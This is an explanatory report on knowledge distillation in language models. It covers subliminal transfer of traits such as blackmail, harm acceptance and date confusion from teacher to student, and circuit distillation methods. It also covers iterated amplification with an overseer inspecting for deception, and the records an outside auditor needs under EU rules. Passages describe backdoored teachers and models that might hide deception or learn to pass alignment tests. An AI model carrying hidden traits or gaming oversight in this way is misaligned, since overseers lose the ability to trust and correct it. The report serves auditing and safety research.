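The Google DeepMind team argues that subliminal learning doesn't explain its results. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. Teachers also showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail, and the team would expect subliminal learning to pass on traits more uniformly.

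The argument from initialisation is better than the argument from unevenness, because it rules out the strong form of the effect. The argument from unevenness is weak because subliminal learning is itself uneven. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, for example, numbers transmitted a preference for cats but not one for raccoons. The date experiment gives a separate reason for doubt. Gemini's completions on prompts about dates were enough to produce date confusion, so in that case at least, the content of the data was plainly related to the trait.

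Traits might also transfer through a persona, but the team thinks a single "Gemini" character is unlikely to explain all three traits because they responded so differently. Students do pick up some of a teacher's identity. According to *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers and 45.5% after training on answers written by people. To test whether identity carried the negative emotion, the July follow-up deleted every completion that named Gemma, Google or a related product. The student stopped identifying as Gemma but was just as negative, so that trait, at least, didn't depend on the student identifying as its teacher.

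*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026) makes it harder to distinguish subliminal from ordinary learning. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen 3 32B towards opposite choices in 22 scenarios. One tended to accept harm to people to reach a goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The completions contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers trained students from three model families on one teacher's correct answers, then tested them in scenarios where they managed an operation and had to choose between its goals and people's safety.

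In all three families, students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting one. For two of the students, Tang and Yen also excluded the divergence tokens from the training loss. These are the positions where the two teachers would write different words, and they made up about 2% of each completion. The table gives the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students, in percentage points.

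| Positions left out of the loss | Qwen 2.5 7B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions, same number | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

A few ordinary-looking words, such as "how" and "rather", therefore carried much of the effect on Granite and a smaller part of the effect on Qwen 2.5. The transfer also survived when another model rewrote the answers. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made the students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher was still less cautious than the student of the original Qwen model.

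These results weaken the argument from initialisation, because a trait passed between unrelated models through data with no visible connection to it. They don't show that Gemini's traits are passed on in the same way. Tang and Yen built their teachers to differ in one disposition. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, whose two versions produced almost identical Granite students, and it didn't consistently extend to how often students complied with harmful requests.

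Rarer behaviour seems harder to pass on through text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every time a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' logits could inherit substantially more. A filter that seems to work when students train on text may therefore fail if the developer switches to logits.

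## Training a student to copy a chosen circuit

The Google DeepMind team kept finding traits in its students that it had tried to filter out. A few researchers instead choose a mechanism that the student should take from its teacher, train for it, and then check whether the student has it. This might be worthwhile because a student can lose abilities that nobody chose to drop. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT-2 lost its teacher's ability to pick out indirect objects in this way.

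### Defining a mechanism by what a model ignores

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, a workshop paper from 2023, proposed a definition of shared mechanisms that doesn't require looking inside either model. An almost identical abstract exists under the title *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*

Suppose a few factors z, such as an object's shape and its background, determine an image. A model f uses mechanism I, a subset of those factors, if changing all the others leaves its output the same:

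f(image made from z′) = f(image made from z), whenever z′ and z agree on the factors in I

If a classifier still outputs "cat" when the grass behind the cat is replaced with carpet, its output doesn't depend on the background. Two models whose outputs are unaffected by the same changes share a mechanism in this sense, even if their circuits are different. Read literally, the condition also holds for any larger set of factors, so the smallest set that satisfies it is the useful one.

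To test students against this definition, Wu and colleagues made images with up to three clues to the class: a photograph, a picture of a piece of clothing, and a box of scrambled pixels whose position indicated the class. The teacher's and the student's training images could contain different clues. When both sets contained the box, the student learned to read it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph, as its teacher had. A student could also learn a clue that its teacher had never used. If the teacher relied on the box and the distillation images also contained matching clothing, the student could learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs by using the clothing instead.

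Jacobian matching tries to prevent this by comparing how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Penalty = ‖J_student(x) − J_teacher(x)‖²

J is a Jacobian like the one in the theorem about owls, but it measures how the output responds to small changes in the input instead of the weights. Suppose the teacher's score is x₁, the evidence from the photograph, and the student's is x₂, the evidence from the box. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image, the two outputs match and the ordinary loss is zero. But the teacher's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the student's is (0, 1), so the penalty is 2.

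The experiments were less clear-cut than this example. On the images, Jacobian matching made students somewhat less likely to learn clues found only in their own data, an effect Wu and colleagues describe as subtle. In a second task, the label followed a complicated rule about a string of bits, and a simple shortcut often gave the same answer. Jacobian matching helped students learn the rule faster from a teacher that used it, but students never learned the rule when the shortcut worked for every distillation example. Contrastive distillation, which matches the networks' late features, brought the outputs closest to the teacher's but lowered accuracy by around 40% when training stopped at the same point. The researchers warn against generalising from these datasets.

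### From a circuit to a loss

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) chose the mechanism to copy at the level of attention heads. Their main task was entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are. For example, given a prompt in which the apple is in box F and the key is in box C, the model might have to say what box F contains.

The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that this training strengthens the circuit that Llama models already use for entity tracking. The students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

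The first step was to find the teacher's circuit by path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. The investigator takes a head's activations from a prompt with random boxes and objects and inserts them into the clean run along only one route, for example from that head directly to the output. The score is the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The search starts at the last token, with the "value fetcher" heads that bring the object's name to the output, then works backwards to the heads that supply their information, such as the position of the right box.

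The second step was to match each head in this circuit to one in the student. Wadhwa and colleagues compared heads by the effect of ablating them:

impact of a head = performance of the intact model − performance without that head

partner of a teacher head = the student head with the most similar impact

For example, if removing a teacher head lowered accuracy by 10 points, its partner would be a student head whose removal lowered accuracy by about as much. The researchers describe this rule as heuristic. Two heads can matter equally but do different jobs, such as finding the box and fetching the apple.

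The third step was training, with a loss of this form:

Loss = cross-entropy on the answers + λ × misalignment of the matched heads

The loss includes a misalignment term, weighted by λ = 0.5, that falls as the CKA between matched heads rises. If misalignment is 1 − CKA, heads with a CKA of 0.6 add 0.2 to the loss. The researchers froze everything in the student except its circuit heads, which were 11 to 15% of its attention heads, and the keys and values that these heads share with their neighbours.

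### Gains on two tasks

The second task tested theory of mind. In each story, two characters fill containers with different drinks, sometimes out of each other's sight, and the model has to work out what one of them believes. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter students. "Circuit" is the accuracy when only the circuit's heads operate. The teachers scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind.

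| Training of the student | Entity tracking | Circuit | Theory of mind | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 65 | 55 | 54 |
| All weights, answers only | 75 | 66 | 60 | 55 |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 76 | 66 | 61 | 55 |
| Circuit heads, answers only | 73 | 69 | 59 | 55 |
| Circuit heads, alignment only | 68 | 68 | 52 | 47 |
| Circuit heads, answers and random pairs | 58 | 54 | 49 | 44 |
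| Circuit heads, answers and whole layers | 75 | 71 | 61 | 57 |
| Circuit heads, answers and matched heads | 77 | 73 | 64 | 61 |

Circuit distillation did best on both tasks. The 3-billion-parameter student reached 82% on entity tracking, compared with 78% for ordinary distillation, and 65% on theory of mind, compared with 63%. The differences from the answers-only students were statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

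The circuit's own accuracy gives better support to the method. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers raised the student's entity-tracking accuracy by 7 points but the circuit's accuracy by only 1, so most of what the student learned depended on other components. Training with matched heads raised the student's accuracy by 9 points and the circuit's by 8. Freezing the other weights explains some of this, because training just the circuit heads on answers alone raised the student's accuracy by 5 points and the circuit's by 4.

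Which heads are paired also matters, since aligning random pairs made the students worse than before training. But aligning whole layers, a form of feature matching that needs no pairing of heads, produced half of the improvement from 73% to 77% on entity tracking.

Before distillation, the 1-billion-parameter student's circuit alone scored 65%, while random sets of heads scored about 3%. The student therefore already had a working circuit, and training strengthened it. The experiment doesn't show whether the method can install a mechanism that a student lacks.

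Wadhwa and colleagues also fine-tuned small models directly on the arithmetic data. These scored 77% and 83% on entity tracking, as well as or slightly better than the circuit-distilled students of the same size. Their circuits alone scored about 4 points lower, so alignment seems to have concentrated the ability in chosen heads more than it increased it. That concentration could still be useful to someone inspecting the model.

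### Whether matched heads do the same job

During training, the CKA similarity between matched heads rose steadily only in the student trained to align them. It hardly changed in the students trained on answers alone, with random pairs of heads, or with whole layers. This confirms that the added loss worked as designed, but CKA can't establish that the heads have the same function. As in the earlier example, CKA stays at 1 when an activation reverses its sign. A student's frozen later layers would process such an activation as its opposite, and only the cross-entropy term discourages that.

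Path patching is a better check because it tests what a head causes. Wadhwa and colleagues defined two measures for it in the 1-billion-parameter models: the share of the 20 highest-scoring heads that belong to the chosen circuit, and the rank correlation between teacher and student scores over the 34 matched pairs. A student whose heads had taken on the same roles as the teacher's should score high on both. However, the check covers only entity tracking and only the first stage of path patching, which finds the value fetchers, so it doesn't test whether the student locates the right box the way the teacher does. A separate comparison of attention patterns used three pairs in which both heads were already among the strongest value fetchers, so its results can't be generalized to the other 31.

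Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *OPMD* that a teacher's activations may not work in a student even when they are mapped to resemble the student's own. They trained a projector (a learned map between two models' activations) to bring the teacher's hidden states as close as possible to the student's. Patching the mapped states into the student could make its answers much worse. When the projector was instead trained to improve the student's outputs, the mapped states helped the student.

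For example, suppose the student's state is (10, 1) and its next layer reads only the second number. Changing the state to (10, −1) moves it a squared distance of 4 and reverses the sign of the number the next layer reads. Changing it to (5, 1) instead moves it a squared distance of 25 but does not change what the next layer reads.

Shi and colleagues therefore built their training targets by passing teacher states through the second kind of projector into the frozen student. They then trained the student to produce the resulting states by itself. The table shows percentage accuracy on 40 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

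| Teacher and student | Outputs matched | Activations matched directly | Usable states matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3 1.7B | 35.3 | 33.3 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics-trained 4B, Qwen 3 1.7B | 33.1 | 29.7 | 40.2 |
| Mathematics-trained 4B, Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.4 |

Direct matching was worse than output matching in the first two pairs and about equal in the third. The third method also benefited from a separate stage of projector training, which the comparison by number of student updates does not count. Still, the results suggest that a training target should depend on what the student can do with an activation.

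An older method trains the student to match the causal effects of its teacher's activations. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) used interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs as patching does, and trained the student to respond to each swap as its teacher did. Compared with standard distillation, this lowered perplexity and improved scores on several language tasks, though such scores are indirect evidence about the student's mechanism.

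### Attention without reliance

In *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), the teacher, Qwen 3 14B, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. An added loss, MISTILL, trains the student to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher at the tokens where the teacher chooses a code. The loss pools attention over many heads in each model, so it doesn't require pairing student heads with teacher heads.

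After training, Saha Roy found the student's 40 most influential attention heads and copied their activations into a run on another patient's summary. The score is the fraction of the student's original preference between two similar codes that this restored. For SmolLM3, a student from another model family, the score was 0.416 before training, 0.476 after ordinary distillation at the same numerical precision, and 0.771 after MISTILL. The student showed no detectable improvement at assigning codes.

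The mechanism did not stay in the heads that the loss had targeted. In one variant, Saha Roy supervised the 40 heads that most opposed the right choice. The score rose at least as much, but at most one of those heads was among the 40 most influential afterwards, so inspecting only the targeted heads would have missed nearly all of the influential ones.

MISTILL students also attended more to the passages that human coders had marked as evidence for a code. If they relied on those passages, deleting the passages should have weakened their decisions more than it weakened ordinary students' decisions. The extra loss was only 1.4% of the decision's strength on one set of documents and indistinguishable from zero on the other. Saha Roy therefore doesn't claim that the student copied the teacher's algorithm.

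### What a chosen circuit leaves out

Training a student to copy a circuit requires knowing the circuit first. Wadhwa and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they chose tasks that other researchers had already studied closely. Saha Roy showed that the search for a circuit is possible in a larger model on a practical task. Removing eight of the teacher's 1,600 heads took away 62% of its preference for a code's first letter. But this required many interventions on one narrow kind of decision, each made at a single token. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a tendency to flatter users would have no obvious token at which to start.

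Success on the chosen task may not extend to other tasks either. MISTILL improved the choice between similar codes but not every decision its loss supervised. When Saha Roy applied it to question answering and programming, it had no advantage over ordinary distillation, and supervising random heads worked better.

The loss also does not keep other traits out. Freezing most of the student limits where training can change it, but one attention head can contribute to many behaviours. The arithmetic training improved entity tracking, which seems unrelated. In the owl experiments, even rank-1 training passed on a preference, although those students shared their teacher's starting weights and the small Llama students here did not. The attitudes to harm that Tang and Yen studied passed without shared starting weights, and circuit distillation also trains on answers.

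Wadhwa and colleagues tested only the two target tasks, so their results don't show how much else the students learned from their teachers. Distilling the same circuit from two teachers that differ only in a planted preference would show whether students pick up the preference along with the circuit.

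## Records and tests that would let an outsider audit a distillation

People who use a distilled model can't train two teachers and compare their students, so they depend on what the developer recorded and is willing to share. AI safety researchers had a reason to care about this before most of the experiments described so far were run, because one proposal for building safe advanced AI relies on distilling a model repeatedly.

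### The copying step in iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person, H, and a simple AI assistant, A[0], that has learned to imitate that person. H then works with many copies of the assistant and gives each one part of a problem. This larger system makes better decisions than H alone, but it is slow and expensive. The next assistant trains to reproduce the system's decisions quickly, H works with copies of that assistant, and the cycle repeats:

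A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in a similar way. Its network produced candidate moves, a search through many continuations improved on them, and the network trained to predict the moves the search selected. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei wrote that they had done only preliminary work on iterated amplification.

The scheme assumes that both steps preserve alignment, meaning that if one assistant acts in people's interests, so does the next. Small risks would add up over many rounds. If each distillation had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, the chance that 50 distillations would all preserve it would be about 60%.

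In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong objected to the scheme's idea of "preserving" alignment at all, because a model is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends messages. Even if A[n+1] behaves as well as A[n] on A[n]'s tasks, it may not behave well when it has larger tasks and wider options. Armstrong had no real objection to the distillation step, and considered whether it works an empirical question.

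The experiments in earlier sections are relevant to the part Armstrong left open, because they show that distillation can drop abilities the trainer wanted and pass on unwanted traits. DistilGPT-2 lost its teacher's ability to identify indirect objects, and students of misaligned teachers became misaligned by training on numbers.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds inspection to the scheme. Each time the system that the model imitates changes, an overseer, made up of a person and the previous version of the model, uses transparency tools and adversarial attacks to check the new version for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. This overseer is at least as capable as any system the model has trained to imitate. But the model could still become more capable than those systems, and even a model weaker than the overseer might hide its deception. Hubinger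 suggests that it may be easier to verify a simpler property that rules out deception, such as choosing outputs by how closely they match a fixed standard and not by their consequences.

In another of the proposals, the model trains on the overseer's verdict as well as on the imitation loss, to prevent deception from developing. The model therefore also learns to satisfy the inspection. Armstrong had warned that applying any imperfect test for alignment over many rounds would select for models that are good at passing it. An auditor has the same reason to keep some tests out of training.

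Hubinger's overseer has access to the new model and an earlier version, but an outside auditor can examine them only if the developer saved both and agrees to share them.

### Requests for disclosure and the European rules

Lee and colleagues, who tried to measure distillation using chatbots' answers, call in their abstract for "more transparent technical reports" and more independent development. In the *Nature* version of the owl study, Cloud and colleagues want safety evaluations to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour.

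The European Union's AI Act already requires some of this. Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data made for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model, in particular through model distillation". It also covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning.

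A provider that made such data must name any teacher already on the market and link to that teacher's own summary if one exists. For other teachers, including the provider's unreleased models, the form requires only "information" and, in some cases, a general description of the teacher's training data. Another field on the form requires a provider that fine-tuned a model already on the market to name that model. From these two entries, a reader could learn that a student started from Llama and trained on R1's text.

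The form doesn't require the provider to report the prompts, the number of completions, how they were filtered, or whether the student trained on text or on probabilities. If the completions came from a free public dataset, the provider reports them in a different section, where it must name the dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. The teacher's name therefore might not appear anywhere. The form also has no field for an unreleased base model that the teacher and student both started from, although subliminal learning is strongest when they share a base model.

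These gaps are less surprising given the form's purpose. The European Commission gives competition as its main reason for asking about distillation, since the answers could help companies find out how others have used their models. The summary's other aims include helping copyright holders and supporting research into a model's risks.

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, which would include R1 if DeepSeek offered it there at its release, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may also leave gaps in the form if they explain why they can't supply the information.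 The AI Office may check whether a provider filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, but it won't check whether particular content went into a model. A correct form therefore identifies some of the teachers, but no one has tested what the model learned from them.

### The records an audit needs

Seven records would cover most of the questions raised by the cases in earlier sections.

| Record | Question it answers |
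|---|---|
| Teacher's checkpoint, system prompt and sampling settings | What could the teacher have passed on? |
| Student's starting weights | What could the student already do, and did it share weights with the teacher? |
| All prompts, including discarded ones | Which situations did the training cover? |
| Completions before and after filtering | What did the filter remove, and what did the student train on? |
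| Loss and training settings | Did the student imitate text, probabilities or activations, and how strongly? |
| Checkpoints saved during training | When did a trait appear? |
| Control student | Would the trait have appeared without this teacher? |

An auditor needs to know the teacher's exact version, because a name such as GPT-4o covers several. Even the exact weights may not be enough without the system prompt. One teacher model was made to prefer owls entirely through its system prompt, and its weights were the same as those of an ordinary GPT-4.1.

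A one-line record of the layers Hugging Face copied to initialize DistilGPT-2 would have kept researchers from crediting distillation with similarities that probably came from the copying.

An auditor needs the prompts together with both sets of completions. In the Gemini experiments, date confusion persisted after the prompts about dates were deleted. An auditor who received only the filtered data would see acceptable completions and no sign that the developer had removed a whole subject. With the discarded prompts, the auditor could see which situations the student had to handle without direct examples.

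Training settings can determine whether a trait transfers. For example, students picked up the planted misspelling "tha" when the teacher weight was high but not when it was low.

Saved checkpoints matter because later training can hide where a trait came from. For example, Rawat and colleagues' method usually failed to identify R1 when the baseline was a model from after distillation.

Of these records, developers are least likely to have a control student, since they gain nothing from it commercially. Without one, an auditor can easily overestimate how much a teacher passed on. In some of Mason-Williams and colleagues' image experiments, distilled students agreed with their teacher hardly more often than the independent controls did.

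### What each level of access allows

#### Outputs only

An auditor who can only query the student can look for false claims of identity, similar answers and the stylistic habits of a known teacher. These tests can suggest who the teacher was. To find out whether a particular trait passed on, the auditor has to test for that trait, and a clean result is limited by the number of attempts. If a trait never appears in n independent runs, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies:

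(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 runs without blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without blackmail, and the result would apply only to prompts like those tested.

An auditor who can also query the teacher can measure how often the teacher and student agree on new inputs. This measurement still needs a control, and the student's starting model may serve as an approximate one if it is public.

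#### The student's weights

An auditor who has the weights of both the student and its starting model can look for changes that have not shown up in the student's answers. Crosscoders and student vectors are two ways to do this.

These methods show what changed during training, but without a control student they can't show whether the teacher caused the change. Outsiders can already use such methods on students built on open models, since the weights before and after distillation are both public.

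#### Both models and the data

An auditor who has everything in the table can compare the student's vector with the teacher's, or search the training data for a hidden system prompt before any student exists, as SALVE does. The most informative test is to retrain the student after replacing the teacher's answers to selected prompts with another model's. If the trait disappears, the original answers caused it.

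An auditor can also use retraining to check the records, which a developer might have falsified or kept carelessly. The auditor trains several students from the recorded weights, data and settings, then compares them with the released one. Repeated runs never match exactly, but if the released student differs from the others much more than they differ from one another, something is missing from the records. A small omission could still go unnoticed unless the auditor happened to test for its effect.

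### What developers disclose now

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) states that the company trained the reasoning model of the same name, which Microsoft released in June 2026, "without distillation from third-party models". This claim is narrower than the model's reputation for being trained without any distillation. The team used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-written material from its sources. It also excluded Hugging Face and similar websites, which host many public collections of model outputs.

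The report also describes repeated self-distillation. During reinforcement learning, the team collected the model's own solutions, fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them, and continued training from there. They did this partly to recover when numerical errors made a training run collapse. Going back a few steps often didn't help, because the fault was already in the weights well before the collapse. Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the solutions carried over the ability without the fault.

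Microsoft AI gives more detail about this process than many developers give about theirs:

- About a million solutions were enough for the student to match its teacher.
- Solutions from several late checkpoints worked better than solutions from the last one alone, once reinforcement learning resumed.
- Including solutions with wrong final answers made little difference, so the team kept only correct ones.
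- For a given amount of text, more varied prompts helped more than extra solutions to the same prompts.

The report also gives the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Of the items in the table, it describes the teacher, starting point and training settings, but it doesn't provide the data.

Self-distillation would also pass on hidden traits most easily. When the team restarted from the teacher's own starting checkpoint, teacher and student shared their initial weights, as in the owl experiment. The team could filter out solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring, but the Gemini results show that a trait can survive such a filter. The account of self-distillation covers performance and stability but includes no test for other traits. The teacher's outputs would also probably count as synthetic data under the European form, which includes outputs of a provider's own unreleased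 models.

The claim about third-party models is hard to check from outside. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the company's data as traceable and argues that developers can't fully understand a model's behaviour without knowing what shaped it. But customers use the model through a cloud service, so they can run only the tests that need only its outputs. If SCOUT found no teacher, that would be weak support for the claim. If it found one, the cause could be AI-written web pages that the filters had missed, since the web pages in the training data run up to September 2025, when such text was already common.

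Other companies' models can also influence training without generating any of the text. Microsoft AI used a small Qwen model to find documents with similar meanings and kept only a few from each group. A full account of what shaped the model would include this step, even though it isn't distillation and the European form excludes this kind of cleaning.

Kyle O'Brien, a safety researcher who used to work at Microsoft, found the MAI-Thinking-1 report interesting because he had the impression that other recent reports on fairly open models rely heavily on distillation and synthetic data. He gives Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra as an example. But a developer can rely on distillation and still document it. DeepSeek's paper on R1 names each student's starting model, gives the number of training samples and explains the rules for filtering them. An outsider knows more about the teacher of those students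 than about the data providers for MAI-Thinking-1.

Olmo 3 comes closer to meeting an auditor's needs. Its prompts and completions are public, the completions come from named teachers, and earlier checkpoints are available. Google DeepMind's team could therefore reuse its prompts, and Rosser and Lee could remove parts of its data and retrain. Neither study needed the Allen Institute's permission or a special agreement.

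### Reasons for keeping the records private

Microsoft AI withholds the full list of its datasets and suppliers "for privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons", and its agreements with suppliers include confidentiality terms. The competitive reason is especially strong for distillation, because a teacher's completions are what a rival would need to train a similar student. Publishing them would give away much of what the developer paid for. Prompts may also contain users' private information.

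These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against keeping the records or showing them to an auditor in confidence. The teacher's name and the student's starting model reveal little about how to repeat the work, and the European Commission, after considering trade secrets, requires developers to publish some of this information. For the rest, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later received the files could confirm that they hadn't changed since the hashes were made, but not that they were complete and accurate to begin with.

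Developers can also object to the cost of storage. The training set for R1's students came to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would take up only about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Storing the teacher's full probabilities for the same text would take about 860 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Keeping only the probabilities of the 32 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to less than one terabyte, and a developer who has saved the teacher's checkpoint can recompute the probabilities when someone needs them.

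A control student requires another training run. For fine-tuning, this adds little. R1's students went through their 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, while Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for pre-training alone. But when distillation is part of pre-training, a full-size control could nearly double the cost of training. A smaller control would be cheaper but might mislead. When Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of training data, the one that did better on scientific and technical text in small models did worse in a model with 23 billion active parameters.

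Some developers can't supply every record. A company that distils from a commercial chatbot never has the teacher's weights, but it can save the version name, the dates, the prompts and every reply. If those records would expose a breach of the chatbot's terms of use, only a legal duty or a customer's demand is likely to make the company keep them.
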